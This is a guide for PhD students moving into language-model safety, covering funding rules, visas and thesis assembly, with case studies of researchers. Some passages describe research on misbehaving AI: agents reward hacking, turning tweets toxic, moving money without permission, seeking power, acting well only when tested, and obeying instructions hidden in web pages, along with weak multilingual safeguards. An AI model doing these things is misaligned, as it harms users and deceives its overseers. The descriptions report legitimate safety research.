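These rules may change soon. In May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed rewriting the government-wide grant regulations, and it took comments until 13 July (OMB, 2026). According to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026), a law passed in September prevents OMB from finalising the rewrite through 11 December. But Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) reports that more than 100 organisations have accused NSF and other agencies of proposing similar changes of their own.

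NSF deferred the 2026 edition of its policy guide to wait for a rewrite, so the 2024 edition still applies, with supplements. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) describes the draft replacement released in July, which would rename the guide and reorganise its 26 chapters. A student should therefore check the terms of her supervisor's particular award. NSF's *Grant General Conditions (GC-1)* (2026), for example, covers new grants and funding amendments from 31 July 2026.

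For someone on a grant, the most worrying part of the government-wide rewrite is the wider power to end awards. *OMB Calls for More Agency Discretion, New Compliance Mandates*, a law firm's summary, describes a proposal to let agencies terminate a grant that "no longer advances agency priorities or the national interest". If that becomes law, a supervisor may be more reluctant to draw attention to a grant by asking to change its aims. Changing them without asking would still be a mistake, since the university might then have to repay the money.

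### A student on a robot grant

Suppose an American student's pay comes from an NSF grant on safe RL for robots that work near people. The grant has three aims:

- to stop a robot from taking dangerous actions while it is still learning
- to detect when a robot earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend
- to test both methods on a robot arm in the supervisor's lab

She wants to study language-model agents instead. She and her supervisor start by reading the full proposal, the award notice and the latest annual report. They mark what the project promised to find out or build separately from how it planned to do so. The title and public abstract aren't enough, because an abstract may describe the topic as "autonomous systems" when every objective in the proposal concerns robots.

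They then compare three possible studies with the grant's aims. In one, a language model plans the arm's movements, and she tests whether the lab's safeguards stop its dangerous plans. This fits the grant well because the objective is still a robot that doesn't hurt anyone. Only the method has changed, so the supervisor tells the research office, notifies NSF and carries on.

Another study is about a coding agent that learns to pass its tests without fixing the program. This is the same kind of failure as in the second aim, but without a robot. If she uses the coding agent for a few weeks to develop a detector and then tries the detector on the arm, her supervisor can reasonably call it a change of method. If she never goes back to the arm, the project has lost part of its objective. The supervisor should describe the plan in a short email to the NSF programme officer, the scientist who oversees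 the grant, and ask whether it changes the method or the objective. NSF encourages such conversations, but a friendly reply from the programme officer doesn't replace formal approval if the plan needs it.

She would most like to study web agents that obey hostile instructions hidden in a page. None of the three aims covers this. The university would have to ask for a change of scope, and NSF could well refuse, because its reviewers chose a robotics proposal. The supervisor would make the strongest case by explaining why the original question has become less useful, what the new work would contribute to the same programme, and who will finish the arm tests.

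The grant restricts only the project, however, so her thesis can be about something else. If a postdoctoral researcher in the lab takes over the arm tests, the lab can still complete the promised work while she writes about web agents. But under federal cost rules, a university can charge someone's salary to a grant only for work that benefits the grant, so another source has to pay for the hours she spends on web agents.

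### Splitting time if the funder refuses

American assistantships commonly pay for 20 hours of work a week. In some departments the rest of the week is for the student's own research, and in others the assistantship and the thesis are supposed to be the same work. Under the first arrangement, a student funded to work on a robot arm can spend 20 hours on it and 20 on web agents, and keep an honest record of both.

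Whether this is practical depends on how long she has left. A first paper in a new line of research takes eleven months, or 22 at half speed. If she has 30 months left and reserves five for writing up, she has 25 for research, which is just enough. With 18 months left, she would have only 13 for research, which is too little.

She could still manage if other money let her work full-time on the new line for part of that period. If she does so for x months and splits her time for the remaining 13 − x, she needs:

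x + (13 − x) / 2 = 11

This gives x = 9, so someone has to pay her for nine months without expecting any robot work in return. If her stipend, tuition and insurance come to $6,000 a month, she needs $54,000 in bridge funding. She also has to find funding for part of the five months of writing up, because the grant can pay her to write about the robots but not about web agents.

A teaching assistantship only partly fills this gap. It frees her from the grant's aims but takes up to 20 hours a week, so she still works on the new line at half speed. A student on an F-1 visa, the usual American student visa, generally can't add a second campus job, because the visa limits campus work to 20 hours a week during term.

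A better source is a supervisor's gift account. Companies and donors sometimes give a laboratory money without specifying aims, and the supervisor can spend it on almost any research the university permits. Many universities also have completion fellowships for students in their last year. If neither is available, the student may do better to choose the study in which a language model plans the robot's movements. It excites her less, but the grant can pay for all of it, and she would still learn to build and test agents.

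### Personal fellowships

NSF's Graduate Research Fellowship is much more flexible. NSF makes the award to the student's university, which pays the student and administers the fellowship. The fellowship has its own guide, separate from the rules for supervisors' grants, and NSF's general grant conditions don't cover fellowships to individuals.

According to Georgia Tech (2026), which summarises NSF's rules for its own students, fellows must keep the major field named in their application during the first fellowship year. After that they can switch to another eligible field. A student who moves from robot learning to language-model agents within a computer science doctorate would probably not be changing her major field. A move to a public policy degree is more doubtful, and she should ask the university's fellowship coordinator before enrolling.

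The fellowship pays for only three years, though, so a fellow who relies on this freedom needs to know how she will be funded afterwards. If she plans to join a supervisor's grant in her fourth year, she should choose a new topic that fits that grant or persuade the supervisor to include her topic in the next proposal. A proposal can take most of a year from first draft to funding, so the second year of the fellowship is a sensible time to discuss this with the supervisor.

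### Training grants in Britain and the EU

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, gives training grants to universities, which then award the studentships. A student therefore raises a change of topic with her university or training centre, not UKRI. The university has to keep her project within the grant's purpose and the remit of the research council that funds it. Robot learning and language-model agents both fall within the remit of the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, so a student who moves from one to the other can usually stay within remit easily.

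A centre's own theme can be narrower. UKRI set up the centre for safe and trusted AI at King's College London and Imperial College London to focus on symbolic methods, which represent knowledge as explicit rules and logic. A student there who wanted to work purely on the internals of neural networks would have to justify that choice more than a student in a general computer science department would. She might propose using logic to specify what an agent must never do and testing language models against that specification.

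The EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie doctoral networks leave less room to change topic. Universities and companies in several countries apply together, and their proposal describes a research project for each doctoral candidate. This description becomes part of the grant agreement. Each candidate then takes a salaried post, typically for three years, to carry out one of the projects.

Changing methods within the project seldom matters. A candidate who wants to replace the project itself should first ask her supervisor and the network's coordinator, and the coordinator may need a formal amendment from the European Research Executive Agency. The change can also affect other members of the network, since she may have agreed to spend several months at a robotics company that has no use for a study of web agents, and another candidate may be waiting for her data. If the change extends her doctorate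 to a fourth year, her employer has to find that year's salary elsewhere.

### AI safety funders

Private funders of AI safety research tend to care more about the work's purpose than its method. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, runs the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship for students working on AI existential safety, which is research that could reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. In past rounds, the fellowship has offered five years of support, including $10,000 a year for costs such as travel and computing. To renew it, fellows send a progress report of about a page each year showing that they are still eligible.

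A fellow who moves from robots to language-model agents can therefore keep the award if her new question is still about existential safety. The hypothetical student who built summarisation systems that don't invent facts might find it harder to argue that her work qualifies, even though it is also about making AI reliable. A fellow who is unsure should send the funder a paragraph about the new direction when she first considers it, because a refusal is much more damaging after she has dropped her old topic.

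Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has supported doctoral students in several ways. Its earlier AI fellowship funded individual students through the fifth year of the doctorate. It has also given career-development grants to individuals and research grants to universities for particular projects. A student on a project grant is in much the same position as the student on the robot grant, except that no government-wide regulation sets the procedure for changing the project. Her supervisor can usually start by emailing the grant's manager, but the research office should see the request if the university signed the grant agreement.

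These funders may also provide bridging money. A request for nine months' support towards a paper on web agents is easier to assess than one for an open-ended change of career, especially if the student attaches results from a two-month trial. But philanthropic decisions can take months, so a student whose funding gap begins in March should apply before January. She should also ask her university whether the grant can be paid directly to her, since this may affect her tax, her existing stipend or, if she is a foreign student, her visa.

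### Extending the money

Administrators use "extension" to mean more time on a grant, more time to submit the thesis or more months of pay. A student who is told she has an extension should find out which kind it is.

A university can usually extend an NSF grant once, by up to 12 months, without NSF's approval. It must notify NSF at least ten days before the grant ends. The extra time must be spent on the original scope of work, and it comes with no new money. If the grant has $36,000 left and the student costs $6,000 a month, the money will cover her for six months, provided nobody else in the lab needs it. A grant with no money left can't be extended this way.

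A grant extension does little to help someone who wants to leave the grant's topic. Under the federal rule, the agency must approve any extension that involves a change in the approved scope. NSF occasionally gives extra money, but only to complete the work originally promised, and the university must request it at least two months before the award ends.

Fellowships and training grants more often extend pay for illness or family reasons than for a change of topic. Under Georgia Tech's (2026) guide to administering NSF's fellowship, fellows can take up to three months of paid leave for qualifying medical or dependent-care needs, but the leave counts toward their three funded years. UKRI's conditions also provide for paid medical and parental leave. Neither scheme normally extends pay for a change of topic. A British student who gets permission to submit six months late may have to live on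 savings during those months.

### Staying in the United States

Foreign students need permission to stay for as long as the new plan takes. Most of those on American doctorates hold F-1 visas and are admitted for "duration of status", meaning as long as they remain properly enrolled. Each student's I-20 form gives an expected end date. If a student won't finish by then, the university's international office can extend the date without applying to the immigration service.

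8 CFR 214.2(f)(7) allows an extension only if the delay has a compelling academic or medical cause, and it lists a change of research topic and unexpected research problems as examples. Academic probation and suspension don't qualify. The student must have kept to the conditions of her visa and must apply before the end date on her form. She must also show that she can pay for the extra time, so a letter confirming her funding is as important as one from her supervisor explaining the change.

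In 2026 the government came within a day of replacing this arrangement. A Department of Homeland Security rule published in July would have admitted students only until the end date of their programme, up to a maximum of four years. Anyone who needed longer would have had to apply to the government, which could refuse at its discretion, with no appeal inside the department (National Law Review, *Court Postpones DHS Fixed-Term Admission Rule for F, J, and I Nonimmigrants*, 2026). The median American computer science doctorate takes well over four years, so most of these students would have needed at least one extension even without changing research direction.

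The rule would also have restricted graduate students' ability to change their educational objective or transfer to another university. National Law Review's *Federal Court Vacates Rule That Would Have Ended “Duration of Status”* (2026) includes changes of academic concentration among the restrictions. A student who moved from robotics to language models within the same degree might not have been affected, but one who needed to change departments or follow her supervisor to another university could have been prevented from doing so.

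A federal judge in Boston postponed the rule on 14 September, the day before it was due to take effect, and struck it down on 16 November. NAFSA (2026), an association of international educators and one of the groups that sued, says the regulations in force on 14 September still apply unless a higher court suspends or reverses the decision. Because the government can appeal, a student who already knows she needs more time has good reason to ask her international office, well before her last month, how early it will process an extension.

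Foreign students often use Curricular Practical Training, work authorisation for jobs that are part of their studies, to spend a summer at an AI company. In August the government told universities to approve it only if the internship was compulsory for everyone on the degree and necessary to complete it. Few computer science doctorates could meet those conditions. New University's *Courts strike down international students’ stay cap, pause CPT limits* (2026) reports that a judge temporarily blocked this guidance on 17 November while a lawsuit continues.

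The ruling didn't immediately restore every student's options. The University of California, Irvine had stopped processing internships taken for course credit, and its international office was still reviewing the court order. A student who needs a summer salary to cover a funding gap should get work authorisation before she gives up an assistantship. She should also track the months she uses, because a full year of full-time training of this kind removes her right to the work period that normally follows graduation.

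### Clearance for a new topic in Britain

Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS) is a security check for foreign postgraduates in subjects whose knowledge could help someone build weapons, including many doctorates in computing and engineering. Citizens of EU countries, the United States and several other allied countries are exempt. Other foreign students on a listed course need a certificate before applying for a student visa, and they describe their proposed research in the certificate application.

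A certificate for safe robot learning doesn't automatically cover research on language-model agents. If the research proposal changes, the student has to apply for a new certificate, normally within 28 days. She also needs a new one if her completion date moves by more than three months, even if the topic stays the same. A change of direction can meet both conditions. The invented student who reruns her experiments on newer chatbots may not have changed her research enough to need a new certificate, but her university's visa compliance team should decide.

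The application is free and can take several weeks, or longer in busy periods. It must include a description of the research, which the student and her supervisor should write together in plain terms, using the same title as in the university's records. She should ask the compliance team whether she can begin the new experiments while she waits. If she also needs to extend her visa, she has to get the clearance first. She'll need the university to confirm her new dates, and she has to apply for the extension before her current visa expires.

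## Making one thesis from work before and after the change

A student who has her supervisor's agreement and enough money to finish still has to turn her papers into one thesis. She didn't plan them as a set, but her examiners will expect them to belong together. A paper-based thesis is usually the easier format, because she can leave the papers mostly as they are and connect them in the surrounding text.

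### What universities require

Universities differ on how many papers a student needs and whether a journal or conference must already have accepted them. In Estonia, the University of Tartu's *Doctoral thesis as an integrated collection of research publications* requires an introductory chapter and three peer-reviewed, accepted papers, though the university can admit one paper with two favourable expert reviews instead. The University of Auckland (2026) also allows manuscripts that the student has only submitted. In Ireland, UCD asks for papers of publishable standard and leaves the number to each school (*Production of Alternative Thesis Format*, 2024), while Scotland's Heriot-Watt University sets no upper limit on the number of papers.

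The difference matters most when a student changes direction late. Suppose a student has two accepted papers on summarisation and one on agents that is still under review. She could submit her thesis at Auckland now, but at Tartu she would have to wait for a decision or ask for the exception. If the conference rejects the paper, she could easily lose another three months.

Some universities also restrict when the work can be done. Dublin City University's *Guidelines for candidates, supervisors and examiners on PhD by publication* (2024) allow only papers based on work done while the student was registered, "without exception". That excludes work from a job before the doctorate. It could also exclude a paper from a leave of absence, if the university doesn't count the student as registered during it. Current students should check the newer edition, *Guidelines for candidates, supervisors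 and examiners on the ‘PhD by Publication’ format* (2025).

Authorship rules can be awkward in machine learning, where students rarely publish alone. The University of Essex's *Thesis as a Series of Papers* requires the candidate to be the sole author of at least one paper and the main contributor to the others. DCU's 2024 edition also accepts a "significant" contributor. Essex and Heriot-Watt both want a separate authorship statement, and Heriot-Watt wants it signed.

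A good contribution statement is specific about who did what. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) records that Robert Kirk, then a doctoral student, led the work, developed the formal definitions and wrote the full manuscript. Amy Zhang wrote parts of four sections and an appendix, and two supervisors gave advice and comments. An examiner can tell from this what to ask Kirk about. Such a statement is much harder to write three years later, when a student who has changed direction may no longer be in touch with her earlier co-authors.

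Almost every university wants the papers to be coherent, but examiners have a lot of room to decide what that means. The University of Edinburgh (2024) requires "a coherent body of interrelated work", comparable to a conventional thesis, with opening and closing text that makes each paper work as a chapter. Auckland requires an introduction, linking material and a conclusion, and warns that including publications isn't enough alone. Heriot-Watt wants a final critical review that links the contributions.

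The University of Oslo's *General requirements for PhD theses consisting of several smaller works* has the most helpful wording for a student who has changed direction. Oslo may approve a collection "provided that the papers are related and the relationship between them is clearly explained". She can work out that relationship at the end, even if it didn't exist when she began, as long as it is real.

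In the United States, the student's committee usually settles these questions, so a year before submitting, she can show a one-page outline to the people who will judge the thesis.

### How examiners read the result

Golding, Sharmini and Lazarovitch (2014), in *What examiners do*, reviewed 30 articles on thesis examination and identified 11 common practices. Examiners were broadly consistent, and they expected and wanted the thesis to pass. But first impressions mattered a lot, and examiners read partly as ordinary readers, who get annoyed when the presentation distracts them. The review covers theses in general and doesn't measure how often a change of direction causes trouble. Its findings suggest that the student should spend more time on the introduction than its length would justify, since an examiner who understands by page five how the work before and after the change fits together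 will read the later chapters more generously.

Papers are hard to read as a set because each one has to make sense alone. Bournemouth University's *Reflections on examining a PhD by publications or hybrid PhD* (2021) points out that four papers from the same study can seem both disjointed and repetitive, because each repeats the background but leaves out details of the method. After a pivot, the two halves of the thesis repeat each other less but are also less connected. The student can cut duplicated background and use the space to explain methods they left out to meet a conference's page limit.

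Examiners of paper-based theses complain that they can't tell what the candidate did, especially when someone else is first author. Publication at a good conference helps, but examiners can still ask the candidate to correct a published paper's argument, or at least to acknowledge its mistakes in the surrounding text.

The University of Edinburgh's *Examiners' initial report* lists the questions that examiners address in writing before the viva. They consider whether the work is original and significant, whether any of it is worth publishing, whether the student knows the relevant literature, and whether she shows critical judgement about her own work and other people's. Using old models isn't a failing in itself by these criteria, but an old literature review is a problem, because a chapter that stops in 2023 suggests that she stopped reading then. A pivot can help her show critical judgement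 about her own work, since it gives her a good reason to explain what her early method couldn't do.

The examiners also need to know both areas between them. Victoria University of Wellington's *Notes for Examiners* describes a panel of three people with standing in the field, so each half can have a specialist. With two examiners, as is usual in Britain, it helps if at least one has worked in both areas. The student can suggest names to her supervisor, who often makes the formal proposal.

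### Four ways to join the papers

One way to connect the earlier and later work is to ask the same question about different systems. A student who has studied whether RL agents cope with unfamiliar game levels can go on to study whether fine-tuned language models cope with unfamiliar text. The risk is ending up with a question too broad to mean much, such as "How can we make AI reliable?", which would cover nearly any paper in the field. An examiner would ask whether the chapters measure the same thing, so the student needs a definition that applies in all of them. The comparison is most interesting if the answer differs between systems, because the thesis then has a finding that none of the separate papers contains.

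Another way to make one thesis is to use the same method before and after the change. Zhou's University of Washington thesis, *Across the Reinforcement Learning and Large Language Model Spectrum*, ends with RL for language models, including a way to fine-tune agents and a large distributed training system. In the abstract, Zhou links the parts by saying that they "connect RL to LLMs from various perspectives". That is accurate, but an examiner could fairly ask what we learn about RL from seeing it in both settings.

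The student can connect her earlier and later work by describing what she had to change in the method to use it on the new problem. Suppose she used to make small random changes to the furniture in simulated rooms to find ones that make a robot crash, and now searches for web pages that mislead an agent. She can easily tell whether two rooms differ, but two pages with different wording may contain the same trick, so she needs a new measure of variety. The later chapter is only another application if nothing had to change, and it probably uses a different method if everything did.

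A thesis can also study one kind of failure in several settings. *Mitigating Alignment Failures in Artificial Agents*, Schwarzer's dissertation proposal at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, divides alignment failures by when they occur. An agent's objectives may be wrong from the start because they come from imperfect human input. Any practical amount of testing before release may miss rare bad behaviour. Behaviour may also get worse after release, because the agent generalises poorly to new tasks or recognises tests and behaves well only on them. This structure suits a student whose direction may change again, since she can replace the study at one stage and keep the others.

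But similar symptoms can have different causes. An agent that generalises poorly and one that deliberately behaves well in tests may both do worse after release, but more varied training might fix the first without helping the second. The examiner will want to know why the student treats these as a single failure. It helps to name the shared mechanism and describe a similar-looking case that the student excludes.

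The last option is to explain openly why the direction changed. A student who spent two years on sparse autoencoders could present what she built, then the comparison in which a simple probe did better, then the work she did in response. This is convincing when her own experiment prompted the change, because the experiment connects the two halves. It is much weaker when the only explanation is that the field moved on, because the examiner would then ask why the first half is still there and what claim the two halves support together.

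A student doesn't have to tell the examiners every reason she changed direction, such as boredom or the job market. But she shouldn't pretend she planned the sequence from the start, since the examiners can see the publication dates in the bibliography. Many students will need a question or failure that connects the earlier and later work, plus half a page about the change.

The student can quickly check any of these links by writing the connecting claim in one sentence, then swapping one of her papers for an unrelated paper from the same conference. If the sentence still fits, the claim is too broad.

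### Alexander Pan's thesis

*Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents* (Pan, 2026), a thesis supervised by Jacob Steinhardt at the University of California, Berkeley, combines three papers on language models and agents. Its chapters use quite different systems and methods, so unifying them poses much the same problem as combining work from before and after a change of direction, though Pan made no dramatic change himself.

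The earliest of the three papers, from 2023, introduced Machiavelli, a set of 134 text adventure games with labels for harm, deception and power-seeking in more than half a million scenes. Some of the agents that played the games were RL systems trained to score points, and others were language models. The RL agents behaved less morally and sought more power than agents that chose actions at random, but simple measures, such as telling a language model to behave ethically, reduced the harm.

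In the thesis, this comes after a newer paper on what Pan calls in-context reward hacking, which develops while nobody is training the model. In one experiment, GPT-4 repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement, and they became more engaging but also more toxic. Telling it to avoid toxicity didn't solve the problem. In another, agents took more unsafe actions as they tried to get round errors they met while using simulated tools. For instance, a banking agent without enough money to pay a bill might transfer funds from another account without permission.

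In the final paper, Pan and his co-authors trained a second language model, called a decoder, to answer ordinary English questions about the first model's internal activity. They used the decoder to recover hidden instructions and to steer the first model, for example towards less stereotyped answers.

In the introduction, Pan connects the chapters by saying that he models how misalignment arises, measures how common it is, and characterises its presence inside models. This lets him order the papers logically rather than chronologically. A student who changed direction can do the same, and the newest work often makes a better opening.

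The first two studies fit together well because in both, a system does better on its stated goal by causing harm. Pan also compares the new form of reward hacking with the traditional form, which happens during training, and the comparison helps explain both. The decoder fits less well because its experiments mostly concern hidden prompts, personas and bias in chat models, and detecting agents with misaligned goals appears in the introduction as a future use. An examiner might ask for one experiment in which the decoder reads the tweet-writing agent's internal activity, to see whether the drift towards toxicity is visible before the agent writes the tweets.

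The thesis has very little linking text. The introduction takes up three of the main text's 49 pages, which are followed by more than 100 pages of appendices. The contents page lists a discussion at the end of each study but no closing chapter. That much linking text was enough at Berkeley, but a student at Auckland or Heriot-Watt would have to write a conclusion for the whole thesis.

Pan left the WMDP paper out of his thesis, although it was prominent and he was joint first author. The paper presents a benchmark that tests for knowledge that could help someone do serious harm, and a way to remove that knowledge. A student with enough material can also leave out a good paper that doesn't fit, and list it separately in the front matter.

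He had studied mathematics and computer science at Caltech. The Future of Life Institute funded his doctorate through a fellowship, which he credits with giving him the flexibility to pursue riskier projects. In his last year, he also worked on safety at xAI with his supervisor's agreement.

### Robert Kirk's move from games to language models

The change in the systems Kirk studied was much clearer. According to MATS, he received his doctorate from University College London in January 2025 for research on generalisation in language-model fine-tuning and in RL agents. He is now acting lead of a team at the UK AI Security Institute that tests whether models' alignment holds up under stress.

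Kirk's research can be followed through two publication lists, dblp's *Robert Kirk*, a page in a computer science bibliography, and ML Anthology's *Kirk, Robert*. Both include side projects, so they don't show which papers went into the thesis. The table gives the year each of seven papers first appeared.

| Year | Paper | System | Connection with generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Survey with Zhang and colleagues | RL agents | Performance in situations the agent didn't meet in training |
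| 2021 | *MiniHack the Planet* | RL agents in a dungeon game | An environment in which researchers can build new levels |
| 2022 | *Domain Generalization for Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* | RL agents that learn from stored data | Learning from data that comes from several sources |
| 2023 | *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* | Fine-tuned language models | Performance on unfamiliar text |
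| 2023 | *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* | Small, specially trained models | What fine-tuning changes inside the network |
| 2023 | *Generalization to New Sequential Decision Making Tasks with In-Context Learning* | Language-model-style networks that play games | Learning a new task from a few demonstrations |
| 2024 | *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* | Language models | Whether a way of adjusting internal activity works on new inputs |

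The fourth paper, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), compares reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers, with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. In tests on summarisation and following instructions, RLHF did better on unfamiliar inputs but made the answers less varied. The team did some of this work while Kirk was an intern at Meta.

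This paper suited Kirk's background. He already knew RL and had spent a long time on what generalisation means, so the question was familiar even though the kind of system was new to him. Edward Grefenstette, one of the supervisors who advised him on the survey, also co-authored this paper.

The change was gradual. Kirk's papers from 2021 and 2022 are almost all about RL, and several on language models appeared in the autumn of 2023. But a paper on games with several learning players also appeared that December, as did the one on learning new games from demonstrations, which combines the old setting with the newer kind of network. The survey didn't appear in its journal until 2023, more than a year after the preprint, so anyone who looked only at formal publications would have dated his move later than it happened.

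Suppose an examiner objects that an unfamiliar dungeon and an unfamiliar news article have little in common. A thesis of this kind can reply with a definition that covers both:

generalisation gap = score in familiar conditions − score in new conditions

If an agent completes 80% of the levels it trained on and 60% of new ones, its gap is 20 percentage points. If people prefer a language model's summaries to a reference 70% of the time on familiar posts and 55% of the time on news articles, its gap is 15 points. These invented figures don't show that the language model generalises better, because the size of the gap depends on how different the new conditions are. A system that scores 30% on everything has no gap, but it performs poorly. The definition lets the chapters report results in the same form, but the student still has to report both scores and describe how far each test departs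 from the training data.

Co-authorship could also cause a problem in a close-knit lab, because two students may want to use the same paper in their theses. Mikayel Samvelyan and Kirk, for example, were doctoral students in the same UCL group and the first two authors on the MiniHack paper. Students in this position should agree early on who will present the paper as a main chapter, and they should describe the division of work in the same way. Otherwise, their two sets of examiners may read conflicting accounts.

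### What to do with a dated chapter

Even a well-chosen link doesn't bring an old chapter up to date. The student has five main options, and she can choose a different one for each chapter.

The easiest option is to keep the chapter and add an opening paragraph explaining when she ran the experiments, which exact models she used, and which conclusions she still believes. She should also remove phrases such as "current models" and "state of the art" or attach a year to them. This takes a day or two and is enough when the finding concerns a general pattern, or when a later chapter depends on it. She should update the literature review even if she doesn't change the experiments.

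She can also take the experiment that supports the chapter's main claim and rerun it on a current model. If she ran a one-week test before the pivot, she may already have most of the result. A small rerun is enough to detect a large change. Suppose an attack worked in 62% of attempts on a 2023 model and in 8 out of 200 attempts on a new one. The new rate is 4%, with a margin of error that runs from about 2% to 8%, so the rate clearly fell. The chapter then has a result about two generations of models, though she shouldn't claim to know why the rate fell unless she has tested the explanation.

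The main decoder results in Pan's thesis come from Llama 3, and an appendix repeats the hidden-instruction and bias tests on a newer model, Gemma 3. In the introduction, Pan also argues that the feedback-loop research anticipated later problems in Grok and Codex, and that Anthropic has used systems like his decoder. These cases are good evidence that the subject still matters, but they don't show that his measurements on GPT-4 would come out the same today.

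Shortening suits a paper with one lasting result and several comparisons that readers no longer need. A student might cut eight baselines to two and refer readers to the published version for the rest. Universities differ on how much she may change. *Doctoral Candidates*, the University of Auckland's guidelines for students under its older rules, lets candidates update a publication before including it or use only part of it. Wherever she studies, she should tell the reader what she changed, so that an examiner who compares the versions doesn't find an improved number she hasn't disclosed.

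An appendix is a good place for a dataset description, an extra rerun or a method that other people still use. Examiners may not read appendices closely, though, so the main argument shouldn't depend on anything in them. If the student's university requires three papers, she should ask whether a paper in an appendix counts.

She can drop a chapter if the rest of the thesis meets the requirements without it and no later chapter depends on it. Any paper she published from it stays on her CV. Dropping what may be a year of work is often hard, but a weak chapter gives the examiners more to object to. If she drops the chapter because its result was wrong, she should say so somewhere in the thesis, especially if she has published the result.

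### A thesis statement before and after

The invented student who moved from summarisation to web agents shows how the joining might work in practice. Before the pivot, her thesis statement was clear and quite narrow:

> Summarisation systems invent fewer facts if they check each sentence against the source article before including it. This thesis presents a checking method, a set of news articles for testing it, and a comparison with earlier systems.

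She could try to cover the new work by changing "summarisation systems" to "language models" and "invent fewer facts" to "behave more reliably". The result would be so vague that her supervisor could put his own name on it. A better version says what the two halves share and where they differ:

> A system that reads documents for someone should have a justification for each thing it writes or does. The source article justifies a sentence in a summary, and the user's request justifies a web agent's action. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, checking sentences against the article reduced invented facts. In experiments from 2026 and 2027, checking actions against the request stopped agents from obeying most instructions hidden in web pages, but it also blocked some useful actions. The same kind of check therefore helps with both failures, but with greater drawbacks for agents.

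An examiner might still object that the two failures are opposites, because a summariser that invents facts relies too little on the document and an agent that obeys a hidden instruction relies on it too much. This is a good objection, and the student should raise it herself in the introduction. Her answer is that the thesis is about comparing each output with whatever ought to justify it (the article for the summariser, the user's request for the agent), not about how much a system relies on documents.

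She can support this answer with a small experiment on her old data. She takes 200 articles from her summarisation test set, makes a second copy of each with a hidden instruction to recommend a product, and asks a current model to summarise both versions. She then applies each check separately and counts the invented facts and product recommendations that remain. The check against the article may well miss the recommendation, because the text does mention the product, but the check against the request should catch it, because the user only asked for a summary. If so, she has shown on a single set of documents why the thesis needs both checks. If the check against the article catches everything, the agent chapters need a better argument, and she should find that out before the thesis is examined.

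## Students who moved from reinforcement learning or classic NLP to language-model safety

The invented student went from summarisation to web agents in one step. The best-documented real students changed more gradually, and some kept a question or subject from their old field, as Robert Kirk did with generalisation. Their own accounts are the best evidence of why they changed direction, but their publications are more reliable for dating the change, because people tend to remember the order of events as neater than it was.

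### Zheng-Xin Yong: from frame semantics to multilingual safety

Before his doctorate, Yong worked on frame semantics, which studies how words call up familiar situations. The verb "sell", for example, implies a seller, a buyer, goods and a price. He tried to improve this analysis with machine learning. Yong (2024) recalls in *Few Things I Observed after Working in Hyped AI Research Areas* that he was dissatisfied because he couldn't see how methods built on linguistic rules would work for every task in every language.

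Yong made up his mind as he started his PhD at Brown University in mid-2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Many linguists were arguing that language models only repeated their training data, and he found the choice hard. He settled it by analogy with computer vision, where a neural network called AlexNet had made hand-designed image filters unnecessary. He expected large language models to do the same to hand-written linguistic rules. Yong says he is "forever grateful" that his supervisor, Stephen Bach, came from machine learning rather than linguistics.

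Yong therefore dropped his old methods before he had established a line of thesis research, but he kept his interest in languages that NLP researchers neglect. His papers on Underline, a site for conference talks, include one on adapting a multilingual model to languages it hadn't seen and another on generating training data for languages with very little text. He moved into safety in the autumn of 2023, early in his third year, when he and his colleagues found that GPT-4's safeguards were less reliable in some languages than in others.

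For his next safety project, he worked with Cohere For AI, the research lab of the company Cohere, to collect prompts in many languages that lead models to produce toxic text. His team was only halfway through when Microsoft and the Allen Institute for AI released similar work, so they stopped. He and a colleague then took less than a month to write a paper on why training a model to avoid toxic text in one language can also work in others.

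Underline's list shows that the paper exists and that Xiaochen Li is the first of its three authors, but not that the work took a month. That month also leaves out the time Yong had spent on the halted project, which had taught him which questions were open and what resources he could use. He had therefore already done the learning that the break-even rule counts. A student coming from an unrelated topic probably couldn't have worked that fast.

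Yong uses this episode to argue for working on popular topics. If a topic turns out to matter, he says, researchers will have to work on it eventually. He also thinks that a new area has more open questions than people to answer them, and that even the obvious next experiment is valuable there because others can build on it immediately. His argument contradicts the common advice to avoid crowded areas, but his own experience partly supports that advice, since three other papers on the same problem as his 2023 result came out at around the same time. He did well partly because he was quick and had help presenting the finding.

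His argument also depends, as he acknowledges, on choosing a popular topic that is heading in the right direction, and nobody can be sure of that beforehand. Popular topics also attract harsher criticism. At NeurIPS in 2023, a well-known researcher told him in front of a large group that testing models' safeguards was nonsense work.

According to his website, Yong Zheng-Xin was studying by his fourth year how training a model to reason affects its safety and its performance across languages. His CV also lists an internship at Meta, starting in June 2024, on toxicity and bias in multilingual speech models. His methods and questions have changed, but almost all of this work would fit in a thesis about multilingual AI.

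### An NLP student who left

The doctoral student in NLP saw the same pace of change but drew the opposite conclusion, and announced a break from research in 2023, after five years. The student still enjoyed research, but language models had become good enough for companies to use, and the student wanted to work on the practical difficulties, such as connecting a model to an organisation's own data.

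The student gave up full-time research but hoped to stay able to read and judge it. They planned to read a paper a month, advise some junior students and try to submit a paper a year. They admitted that even the reading target was optimistic, and regretted losing sharpness. They wrote the announcement when they left, so it is good evidence of their reasons but no evidence of how the decision turned out.

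### Micah Carroll: from changing preferences to user feedback

Carroll started by studying cooperation between people and RL agents. He writes on his website that he is probably best known for that work and for the Overcooked-AI benchmark, which uses a cooking game. In 2022 he was a second-year doctoral student at Berkeley, supervised by Anca Dragan and Stuart Russell, according to Wonderfest's *Micah Carroll*. By then he was also studying how recommender systems trained with RL, such as those that choose what appears in a news feed, might change what their users want.

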